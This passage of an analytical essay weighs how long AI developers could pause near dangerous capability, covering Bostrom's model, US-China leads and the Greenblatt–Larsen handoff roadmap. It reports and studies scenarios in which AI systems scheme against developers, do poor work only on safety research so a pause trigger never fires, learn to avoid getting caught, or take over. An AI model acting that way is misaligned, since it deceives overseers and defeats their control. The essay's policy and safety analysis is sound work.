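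Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a sensible view, so its implications are worth working out separately. He thinks governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. He accepted that love for one's children favours a later launch, but pointed out that love for one's parents favours an earlier one. He said the wish that the world shouldn't end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, which he had planned and then left out.

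That omission greatly affects how long a pause should last. One commenter recalculated the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Each person still expects about 1,000 more years of life, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. Every wait in Bostrom's basic table grows by at least four years.

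Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already considered the choice for humanity as a whole. In his model, the reason not to wait forever is that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, might destroy humanity first. If the yearly chance of that is h, the stopping level becomes h/(k + h). With an illustrative h of 0.1%, a 5% risk that halves every month justifies a wait of about 9 months, compared with 4 under Bostrom's rule. A 20% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies a wait of 29 years, compared with 8 months.

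So the ethical dispute has a modest effect on the answer if safety work is very fast, and an enormous one if it is slow. Someone who cares about future generations could still accept a pause of months, but only if they believe the risk falls steeply in that time. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he found that selfish actors would accept a higher risk.

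### How long people would live

Bostrom's rule depends on a successful launch extending life enormously. Several commenters called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, but changing it to a billion, which makes m₁ practically zero, raises the stopping level in the first worked example only from 1.04% to 1.07%, because 1,400 years is already so long compared with 40. One commenter was therefore wrong to think that a billion would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases.

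A longer wait would be worthwhile if superintelligence extended lives by much less. If it gave people 60 more years instead of 40, the wait in the first example would grow from 1.3 to 1.7 years. For a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the wait would grow from 8 months to almost 11 years.

Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence, and people would then lose less by waiting. Bostrom tests an extreme case in which the death rate drops to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI becomes possible. If AGI arrives now with a 50% risk, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years, and to 14.9 years if he also halves the discount on future life. Critics complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. He gave no estimate in reply, but he agreed that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait. He added that AI short of superintelligence might bring about such progress, which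 he counts as another reason to pause as late as possible.

He thinks that if the death rate changes suddenly around that time, it is more likely to rise than fall, for instance because AI has helped someone make a biological weapon or has set off a war. If it doubles during the pause, the best pause for a 20% risk falls from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

Another commenter, cousin_it, pointed out that the model ignores launches that go wrong without killing anyone, for example if a few powerful people used an obedient AI to dominate everyone else forever. If failure can be worse than death, the developer should wait for a lower risk than Bostrom's formula gives.

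### How a pause can do harm

All these calculations assume that a decision-maker can start and stop a pause at will. Bostrom knows this is unrealistic and lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, but his figures don't account for any of them.

Like Karnofsky, Bostrom fears that pausing too early will look like a false alarm and damage credibility. He thinks calls for a pause that governments ignore could do the same. Badly written rules could also divert effort into paperwork without addressing the real dangers.

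Other harms come from work that continues out of sight. Developers might move to less careful countries, or governments might exempt military projects, which would put more AI research into secret programmes with destructive aims. States that had agreed to pause might cheat or accuse each other of cheating. An overhang could also make progress explosive when the pause ended. In the worst case, dangerous models would by then run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control them.

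Bostrom also worries that enforcing a long pause might require a powerful system of control and push the world towards totalitarianism. He thinks a temporary moratorium might become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, because the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer. By the time they grew old, others with the same preference would have replaced them.

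One commenter answered that many of these items describe failed pauses, and that military competition over AI is already under way without a pause. The first point is fair for the items about cheating and relocation. But a government choosing a policy has to consider how likely it is to fail, so those items still count against a pause. Most of the political dangers apply much less to a company that stops for four months than to a worldwide ban.

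Bostrom similarly distinguishes a pause by the leading developer from a government moratorium. He finds it relatively attractive for the leader to use its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. A moratorium could last longer but would carry more of the dangers he lists. He also sees room for a limited deal between these options, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle. Relying on the leader alone would allow a pause of only a few months, by his estimate, which is less time than many of his own results call for.

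## How competition limits the length

Bostrom's estimate of a few months reflects how far ahead the leading developer is likely to be. A company or country that slows down alone uses up its lead, and once the lead is gone, a rival can build the dangerous system anyway.

How long a company can pause depends on its lead over the nearest rival that wouldn't also pause. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan in which the leading companies that take alignment seriously pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. A single careful company that is six months ahead of everyone else could pause for six months. If two careful companies are two months ahead of a careless third, they could pause for two months, regardless of the gap between them.

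A developer could also stay stopped after a rival catches up. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes an option that Greenblatt and Larsen call self-immolation, in which the company stops scaling, lets others overtake it, and puts everything into safety research that it can pass on to whoever reaches transformative AI first. This would also show governments that the company takes the danger seriously. Greenblatt and Larsen suspect that competitors wouldn't apply the research successfully, though they admit that this is a convenient thing for a company to believe. They think chief executives would almost certainly refuse this option. Competition therefore limits the length of a pause mainly for developers that intend to stay in front, and in practice they all do.

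### Where the idea came from

In *Situational Awareness*, an essay from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner said he expected an intelligence explosion within the decade. He argued that the United States should enter it well ahead of China, so that it could give up part of its lead to work on alignment if necessary. He thought a lead of one or two years would be far safer than a lead of one or two months. He also wanted AI companies to tighten their security drastically, because China could wipe out the lead by stealing model weights or research secrets.

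Amodei made a similar calculation in an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. He suggested that a country two years ahead could spend six months of that lead on safety.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, centres on the same decision with much less time available. In the autumn of 2027, researchers at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, find evidence that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them. A Chinese company that stole an earlier model is two months behind. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario has an ending for each choice. In one, the committee keeps using it to avoid losing the race, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds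 from an older model that it understands better. It has time to do this because the US government gives it the computing power of its American competitors. Humanity survives, but a handful of people end up with enormous power. The AI Futures Project now summarises its forecast in *AI 2027* as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power".

### From ten years to almost none

The time available for a pause depends on who agrees to slow down. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes plans for levels of political will ranging from a great deal to very little.

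| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments cooperate internationally to slow AI down | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures extra lead time | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team works inside a company that won't slow down | Almost none |

In Plan C, a single company takes a safety buffer. In Plan D, the team has only a limited share of the company's computing power, which it uses to get safety research out of the AI systems and to prepare for a handoff that might plausibly be safe. *Ten people on the inside*, a post about this situation, describes a hypothetical company that professes concern about AI risk but does little about it, where about ten employees are seriously worried about misalignment.

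Greenblatt adds a Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are personal judgements, and the exact figures matter less than the size of the difference, which comes almost entirely from politics. He still recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, given how likely he thinks each level of political will is.

### How large the gaps are

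The most useful public measure of the gap is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which the research group Epoch AI built to compare models over time. It combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single scale. In a discussion under *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), StanislavKrym used the index to date China's progress. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 23 October 2026, scores 162. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model to beat that score, on 23 April, a gap of six months.

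That figure measures how long ago American models were as good as the Chinese one. Lead time is how long China will need to match today's best American model, which may be longer or shorter. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index, 12 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. American companies had taken less than seven months to get from about 162 to 174. At the same speed, Chinese companies would reach 174 in about May 2027. At half the speed, they would need until the end of that year. If AI is now speeding up the leaders' research more than their rivals', China could need considerably more than six months to match a model that is six months ahead.

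The index also covers only models that outsiders can test. American companies keep some of their best models for internal use, so their real lead is probably longer than the public one, unless Chinese companies are holding back their best models just as much.

Other recent estimates are close to six months. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the American lead at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in November, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. In April the China analyst Kyle Chan had told a congressional committee that Chinese models lagged by "several months or more". Abu Baker remembered *AI 2027* predicting a gap of one to three months, and cites an analysis by the Institute for Progress,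 an American think tank, as evidence that the gap is wider. StanislavKrym corrected his memory of the scenario, which had Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind only after the theft.

So the measurements sit at the lower end of Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months.

One measure is less encouraging for a pause. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), on the trade site ChinaTechNews, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which Chinese models' performance gap with US models fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. But a percentage gap in test scores doesn't convert into months. When the best models get nearly everything right, their scores bunch together even if one model is far better at harder work. The Epoch figure is newer and measures time directly, so it is a better guide to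 how long anyone can pause.

There is no equally good figure for the gaps between American companies. Amodei says they are rarely more than a few months apart. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than one month of lead to use when the time comes to pause. Delays at rival companies also affect the gap. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, believes that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI this autumn by about as much as Anthropic's six weeks. If so, Anthropic's delay may have barely changed its position relative to its closest rival.

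### What shrinks the lead

Theft is the quickest way to lose a lead, because whoever steals a model's weights immediately has the leader's current capability. The thief still needs chips to run and improve the model, which is why China remains two months behind after the theft in *AI 2027*. Amodei said one of the two main purposes of Anthropic's delay was to protect the weights better. Weak security is an obvious thing to fix before pausing on a very capable model, because a thief could otherwise gain more from the pause than the developer does.

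Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing it, by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. RogerDearnaley thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made distillation much harder for Chinese companies, that these companies have begun to fall behind as a result, and that this is partly why American companies now feel able to slow down. Speaking for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that it had also barred companies majority-owned from China from using its models. A simpler defence for a company on a safety buffer is to keep the new model in-house until the pause ends, so that rivals can distil only its older models.

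A leader that pauses may face more close competitors than it counted at the start, because some developers release their model weights and any developer further behind can build on them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and soon posted its weights for anyone to download. Chris McGuire, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, called it the best open-weight model and probably China's most capable.

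Copying does not always make a pause harder to sustain, however. Greenblatt and Larsen consider a case in which American companies with poor security agree to slow down together, and China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models and methods. When the companies slow down, there is less to leak, so China slows too. They call an early slowdown in this case "basically free" and suggest that American companies might then go at whatever speed China would manage without the leaks. How much China's progress depends on American models therefore matters a great deal. If it depends on them heavily, the American lead is easy to lose during a race but fairly secure during a pause. The degree of dependence can't be inferred from a six-month gap on an index.

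### What enlarges it

The US government's main lever is access to chips. Chhabra called it the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022, and about 10% in China. That ratio of roughly seven to one agrees with Wang's estimate and is a little below Parrack's nine to one. Anthropic argued in a 2026 policy paper that America's task is now largely to "avoid squandering our advantage". The paper cited a forecast that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would reach 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Anthropic has an interest here, because the controls it recommends would hold back its competitors.

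Chinese companies get around the controls by obtaining chips through smugglers and renting American ones in foreign data centres. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten the controls. Mowshowitz lists them as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

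A leader with more computing power can't necessarily pause for longer. If it has seven times as many chips but uses none of them to improve its models, its rivals still advance at their own speed. The extra chips do let it run far more AI safety research during the pause and, if a rival catches up, pull ahead again after resuming. Being able to regain the lead matters to someone whose main fear is that China will dominate AI, but it is less reassuring to someone who fears a misaligned system, because a rival that has caught up may already have built one.

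An agreement among American companies would also allow a longer pause, because the limit would be their lead over China rather than their smaller leads over one another. But competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law. Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Abu Baker has suggested that employees could force the companies to act by striking at all of them for two weeks to a month, but concedes that anyone who took part would face a personal risk.

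A treaty would do the most to allow a longer pause, because rivals that have also slowed down aren't catching up. This is how Plan A gets its ten years. Greenblatt and Larsen would use some of the AI labour available during a pause to make such a deal easier, for instance by designing hardware that can prove a data centre is obeying the rules, or by demonstrating the risks to governments. They also discuss using that labour for weapons that would extend a country's lead, but call this "obviously dangerous", partly because a misaligned AI might take control of the weapons.

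### A worked budget

Suppose the leading American companies pause together, six months ahead of China. They want to keep two months for the period after the handoff, which leaves four for the pause. Suppose also that distillation and leaks let Chinese companies advance 25% faster than they would alone. The Chinese companies would then make four months of progress in 4 ÷ 1.25 = 3.2 months, which is the longest the pause can last.

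The longest possible pause is the lead minus the time kept for afterwards, all divided by the rivals' speed, where 1 is their speed without copying. Only the six-month lead and Amodei's figure of 12 come from the sources above. The other inputs are illustrative.

| Who pauses | Lead | Kept for afterwards | Rivals' speed | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company alone | 2 months | 1 month | 1.25 | 0.8 months |
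| All leading US companies | 6 months | 2 months | 1.25 | 3.2 months |
| The same, with heavy copying | 6 months | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| The same, with rivals short of chips | 6 months | 2 months | 0.8 | 5 months |
| The same, at the top of Amodei's range | 12 months | 2 months | 1.25 | 8 months |

Reserving part of the lead for after the pause hurts a company acting alone the most. If its lead is two months, reserving both leaves no time to pause, and reserving one leaves about 24 days. In this example, an agreement between American companies makes the pause four times as long, a larger gain than either better security or tighter chip controls brings. If somebody steals the weights on the first day, every pause length in the table drops to roughly zero.

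All of these pauses are shorter than a year. They fit within the two to nine months of Greenblatt's Plan C, except the single company's pause, which is closer to Plan D.

### Investors, revenue and customers

Companies may end a pause well before rivals catch up, because slowing down costs money from the start. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. When Martin spoke in September 2026, both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, although Altman had just said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. AI stocks fell that week, after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. Investment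 in AI might be as much as 2.5% of the American economy in 2027, so a slowdown would also hurt people who own no AI shares, and they would complain to politicians.

Anthropic has since gone public, so its share price offers a small test of the theory. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading after Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period. The week before, they had dipped below the offer price of $83. Investors evidently didn't regard six weeks as a disaster. But this was one morning's trading in a volatile stock, and the delay took no product off the market. A four-month pause that kept a much better model from paying customers would be a harder test.

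Lost revenue can also shorten the lead. Wang attributes part of America's advantage to the much larger revenue of its AI companies, which lets them hire talented researchers from around the world, including China. A company that gives up sales during a pause has less to spend on staff and chips afterwards.

Amodei thinks competition can also encourage responsible practices. In his November essay, he writes that people have often joined Anthropic because of one of these practices, and that once a few of them tell the companies they turned down, those companies take an interest in it. He writes that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This may help spread embedded evaluators or better testing, which cost little. But the effect seems weak compared with months of lost sales, and Amodei himself is asking for a law.

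### Washington and Beijing since September 2026

Amodei published his first essay on Saturday 12 September. By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him (Parekh, *'All Together Now' in AI*, 2026). Two days before the essay, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had objected to slowing down. Parekh summarizes the US and Chinese governments' first response as "Washington and Beijing pass". Three days after the essay, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI, China closes the technology* (2026) reported that both countries had expressed concern about AI's risks, but this does not commit either country to anything.

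During a state visit later that month, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei welcomed both steps. He also credits the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with recommending industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators. A hotline would help if a swarm of agents escaped from a company's control, and it gives officials a reason to talk regularly. But it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, so it doesn't allow a longer pause.

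Sullivan, who no longer speaks for the government, said in October that the push to stay ahead of China shouldn't compromise safety.

### Is the limit as tight as it looks?

Amodei and Alexander both think a careful company has to plan around its rivals. Amodei objects to a halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Alexander would much prefer a global pause lasting decades, but he objects to people who treat stopping alone as the only ethical choice and have no plan for what happens if everyone else continues. He calls their position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", and thinks it would give up the chance to use a lead well while adding little or nothing to the chance of a global pause.

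In RogerDearnaley's hypothetical example, if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the dangerous system quickly and a 60% chance when someone else does, then Anthropic stopping alone lowers everyone's chances by 20 percentage points.

The calculation assumes that the stop doesn't affect anyone else. Lifland disputes this because he thinks the immediate pause he favours would show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down.

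A rough extension of RogerDearnaley's figures shows how much depends on resuming. Suppose an international deal to slow down would go well 93% of the time, based on Greenblatt's 7% risk under Plan A. For a company, stopping for good then beats carrying on only if the stop has more than a 61% chance of bringing about such a deal. A country that stops, negotiates and resumes if the talks fail loses only part of its lead. If that loss cuts its chances of a good outcome from 80% to 75%, it needs only a 28% chance of a deal. Nobody knows the real probability, and a hotline is weak evidence either way. But a short stop to open negotiations is a much smaller gamble than the one Alexander's opponents are asking companies to take, and arguments against stopping for good don't apply straightforwardly to a short stop.

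Other writers think the current gap is already large enough for companies to do more than they have offered. Abu Baker argues that the United States could slow down for a month without risking its lead over China, so only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would need to agree to the first part of a slowdown. The measurements are consistent with his argument, since a month is a sixth of the current gap. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz, who shares that view. Ordinary safety rules would reduce the lead even less. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimated that the concrete measures safety advocates ask for would cost only 1% or 2%, compared with a tenfold advantage in computing power.

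Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the idea of saving up a lead. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) he points out that a company has to get ahead before it can spend a lead, so the plan requires careful companies to accelerate now. He thinks this is the same in practice as the openly nationalistic case for racing. CA23 similarly reads Anthropic's conduct as a race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, followed by a pause. Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, though he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Buterin's objection is stronger against a company that is still trying to get ahead than against one that already is and has to decide what to do with its lead.

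The race itself is also arguably a choice. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces it to American policy from 2021 onwards, when a general worry about misuse of advanced AI narrowed to a worry about China, and then to the sweeping export controls of October 2022. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* adds that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models and spreading AI through the economy than about reaching AGI first. If so, Beijing might not use an American pause to rush to the threshold. But DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI, and a Chinese company could reach the threshold even if its government hadn't made that a priority.

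Chip export controls and a treaty with China could each lengthen a pause, but the controls may make a treaty harder to reach. They slow China down and so enlarge the American lead, but if the Cairo Review is right, they also give Beijing a reason to see talk of safety as another way to keep it behind. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while holding firm on the controls. That protects the months the United States already has, but it may reduce the chance of a treaty, which is the only way to extend the pause by years.

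## What should start the clock

If competition leaves a careful company only a few months to pause, it could waste most of them by stopping at the wrong moment. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen's roadmap, a supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, is the most detailed attempt so far to work out when to pause. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and ranked second of 413 entries for forecasting AI in 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027* and, with five others, *AI 2040*, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

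In that scenario, which they would prefer, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project. The roadmap is for a company that has to manage without such a deal. It could also guide a US government that was willing to regulate its AI companies but unwilling to fall behind China or sabotage Chinese projects.

Greenblatt and Larsen recommend the plan only when time and resources are scarce, because they think an AI takeover is arguably the plan's most likely outcome. The company would sometimes go ahead despite substantial danger, because waiting would expose it to greater dangers from outside, and it might never get a confident estimate of the danger. Greenblatt and Larsen expect real companies to act much less reasonably than this.

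### The four phases

| Phase | When it begins | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | The company develops safety methods on models too weak to be a major danger |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AI speeds up AI research labour about three times | The company guards against sabotage and gets as much safety work as it can from its models |
| Pause | AI is just capable enough to take over AI research and safety work | The company stops scaling and tries to make its models trustworthy enough for a handoff |
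| After the handoff | People let the AI systems take charge | The AI systems build their successors and deal with rivals |

A threefold speed-up means AI helps as much as if every researcher worked three times as fast. Greenblatt and Larsen also end the preparation phase if AI can do virtually all the work that a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. They chose this boundary because, at around this point, models become very useful for safety research and also capable enough to cause serious trouble by scheming, which means secretly working against their developers while appearing to cooperate.

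Safety research speeds up less than other AI research because good work is harder to recognise. In one estimate, Greenblatt and Larsen assume that if AI multiplies ordinary research labour by R, it multiplies safety labour by R^0.6. When ordinary research speeds up threefold, safety research speeds up by a factor of 1.9, and when ordinary research speeds up fifteenfold, the factor is 5.1. By this formula, a company that pauses for four months at the start of the second phase, when the speed-up is threefold, gets about eight months of safety work done. If it waits until the speed-up is fifteenfold, it gets about 20 months of work done in the same four months.

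By the same formula, each further month of unrestricted research leaves safety further behind. Labour on capability grows 1.6 times as much as labour on safety at a threefold speed-up, and three times as much at a fifteenfold speed-up. Beyond that point, Greenblatt and Larsen expect the real gap to be somewhat wider than the formula predicts.

### Why stop at the minimum

The pause begins at a level called Min-H, for "minimum handoff". A model at Min-H may be misaligned, and it may have narrow weaknesses as long as developers can fix them without making the model more capable in general.

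A company that stopped well below Min-H would have to scale up again before it could hand anything over, and would then need time to check the stronger model. Going well above Min-H brings different problems. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt argues for handing over to AI systems no smarter than top human experts. Such systems might already run more than 30 times faster than people, and smarter ones would be harder to check and more likely to scheme. He also suspects that beyond some level, extra capability makes it harder to get honest, competent work on problems where people can't judge the answer, though he says this depends on how AI training generalises.

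The plan assumes that a company can reach Min-H without a catastrophe. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some extra risk of losing control on the way there because they think the additional time at the threshold removes more risk than getting there adds.

Recognising Min-H may be harder than reaching it. Larsen's 80% confidence interval for how much AI will speed up research labour at that point is 5 to 100 times. The range is wide because Min-H depends on a model's weakest relevant skill. If AI stays poor at conceptual research that is hard to check, it could speed up ordinary AI research enormously before it could take over safety work. A company that followed the definition literally would keep scaling during that time, which seems to me the plan's most dangerous feature.

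Greenblatt and Larsen define an upper limit, Max-C, which is the highest capability at which a company can still contain its models without giving up too much. They expect Max-C to be above Min-H but aren't sure. If it is below Min-H, the company will lose control of its models before it reaches the planned stopping point.

### Why some of the lead must remain

After the handoff, the AI systems have to keep each new generation aligned while other developers catch up. They can try to stay ahead, or they can slow rivals down through a deal, regulation or sabotage. If they find a way to align advanced AI that takes few resources, they can also give it to everyone else.

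Keeping each generation aligned takes effort that a reckless rival would put into capability. If alignment takes as much effort as capability research, the leader advances at half its rival's speed, and a one-month lead lasts two months. If alignment takes ten times as much effort, the same lead lasts only about five weeks, and the leader makes almost no progress in that time.

Greenblatt guesses that AI systems that start out trustworthy would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. He expects the company to be guessing too when it divides its lead between the pause and what follows. Evidence of scheming would be a reason to pause for longer and faster rivals would be a reason to pause for less time, and a company could easily face both.

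### When to stop earlier or later

The clearest reason to stop before Min-H is that the company no longer expects to be able to control smarter models. A company with an unusually large lead can also stop early and still have time for a second stop at Min-H, but Greenblatt and Larsen think such a lead is unlikely. In their remaining case, China advances mainly on leaked American work. American companies that had slowed to China's pace might then use their lead to stop at Min-H, or they might never stop completely.

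Continuing past Min-H makes sense if safety research is going slowly because the models aren't capable enough. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt this will happen, because they expect human understanding to be the bottleneck. In that case, smarter models would only wait while people checked their work. A company might also continue if it had a method it was confident would prevent scheming in stronger models, or if it needed those models for something other than a handoff, such as enhancing human intelligence.

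A safety team may be unable to stop its company from training stronger models. In that case, the team might do best to wait until those models can help it finish the most basic work quickly.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to miss the threshold in practice. They predict that companies will scale too fast and put off any deliberate handoff because they want to keep people involved. Control would then pass to the AI systems anyway, as people became too slow to follow what was happening.

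### Research speed-up as a trigger

A simpler rule would start the pause when AI speeds up a company's research by a set amount, but companies don't yet have a good measure of this. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday, up from less than one before June. A day of an agent's time isn't equivalent to a day of a researcher's, so this figure doesn't show that research has reached the roadmap's threefold speed-up. The agents did very little high-level planning, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures, partly because experiments need computing power as well as labour.

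OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), focuses on the agents' uneven abilities. The agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Agents that fail three-quarters of the time at an important part of engineering can't do virtually all of a research engineer's job. They are even further from Min-H, and OpenAI's own target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

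METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help suggests that the preparation phase may nevertheless be ending. Progress also depends on computing power, so the speed-up in labour was probably larger. If the rate of progress rises with labour to the power of 0.6 (an illustrative figure), doubling that rate takes about 3.2 times as much labour (2^(1/0.6)). Greenblatt and Larsen's second phase begins at roughly that level.

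This trigger can fire late because the figures take time to collect. OpenAI published its August figures in September and its October figures in mid-November. If AI were speeding up research labour fifteenfold, a month's delay would let a company do 15 months' worth of ordinary research labour before anyone knew it should have stopped.

A company can also choose a convenient measure. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, for example, but the company's computing power had also grown, so someone could argue for almost any estimate of AI's contribution. This trigger would be harder for a scheming model to cheat than a short test, because the model would have to do poor work for months. But it could do poor work only on safety research, where people are least likely to notice. The company would then conclude that the model hadn't reached Min-H and keep scaling.

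### Dangerous capabilities and incidents

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could do a particular kind of serious harm. On 7 August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research systems because early test results suggested it might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks under the company's safety framework. Acting before there is proof is a sensible way to use these tests, since proof may come too late.

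The tests cover only dangers that someone has thought of, and a model can deliberately do badly on them. They also don't necessarily measure progress towards an intelligence explosion. A model might be dangerous as a hacker long before it can run AI research, or the reverse.

Companies can also respond too narrowly. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the company's restrictions. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall, which implies that total use dropped by only about 2%. The restrictions may have improved security, as intended, but a trigger that restricts one model will not by itself slow a company's research much.

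An incident is harder to dismiss than a test result. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it tightened its systems. That pause didn't require a forecast or an agreed benchmark. But an incident can trigger a pause only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. A company might also decide that the incident was too minor to count, or keep it secret.

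This trigger can become less reliable with use. A company that catches a model misbehaving may train it not to do the same thing again. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that this could teach the model to avoid getting caught, so that the company detects fewer incidents even though the model is no safer. They would accept such training in some cases, for instance when the company has many other ways to detect scheming.

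Greenblatt and Larsen also advise keeping records that outsiders can check, because rivals may suspect a company of staging an incident to persuade them to slow down. Ideally, good evidence of scheming would lead governments to agree on a much longer delay. If it didn't, Greenblatt and Larsen think the company should be ready to keep using models that it has repeatedly caught misbehaving. Under their plan, even clear evidence of scheming doesn't automatically start the pause.

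### Jumps in capability and time remaining

A company could instead pause whenever a new model is much better than the last one. Nobody would need to know in advance which level is dangerous. But if the trigger is a gain of five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and each model is compared with its immediate predecessor, the company can improve by two points at a time and never pause. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period, as annawang proposes, would trigger a pause at the third two-point gain.

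American models recently gained 12 points in less than seven months, so a five-point trigger would fire about every three months at that pace. Such a trigger suits short, repeated waits better than a single long stop. It could also miss the step that matters most, because the improvement that takes a model past Min-H might raise its score on a general index by only a point or two. For unreleased models, outsiders would often have to rely on the company's own scores.

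Some supporters of a longer pause would set the limit by how much time remains before AI becomes dangerous. They take the idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Under one version, development would stop while a skilled, well-funded team still needed two or three years to build a dangerous system. If someone published a more efficient training method, the permitted level of capability would fall.

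This accounts for better models speeding up the remaining work, which a fixed limit on capability does not. But it replaces a measurement with a forecast, and a company that wants to continue can always find a forecaster who predicts a later date. If full self-improvement is one or two years away, as some people believe, we have already passed the limit. The long margin is meant to give inspectors time to catch cheating under a treaty, but a company with a six-month lead can't stop two years early and still be ahead when the dangerous model arrives.

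### Using several triggers

Since each trigger can miss something that another would catch, a company might reasonably watch all of them, but this would produce more false alarms. If four independent triggers each have a 10% chance of going off needlessly in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%. A company with a six-month lead could lose much of it by pausing for a false alarm.

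The company can limit the loss by matching its response to the evidence. It might respond to a jump in test scores by waiting two weeks and checking the model more closely, and to a threefold research speed-up by moving staff to safety work and tightening security. It could reserve the months-long pause for strong evidence that a model is close to Min-H or that the company can no longer contain the model.

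## How much delay a stop or a waiting period buys

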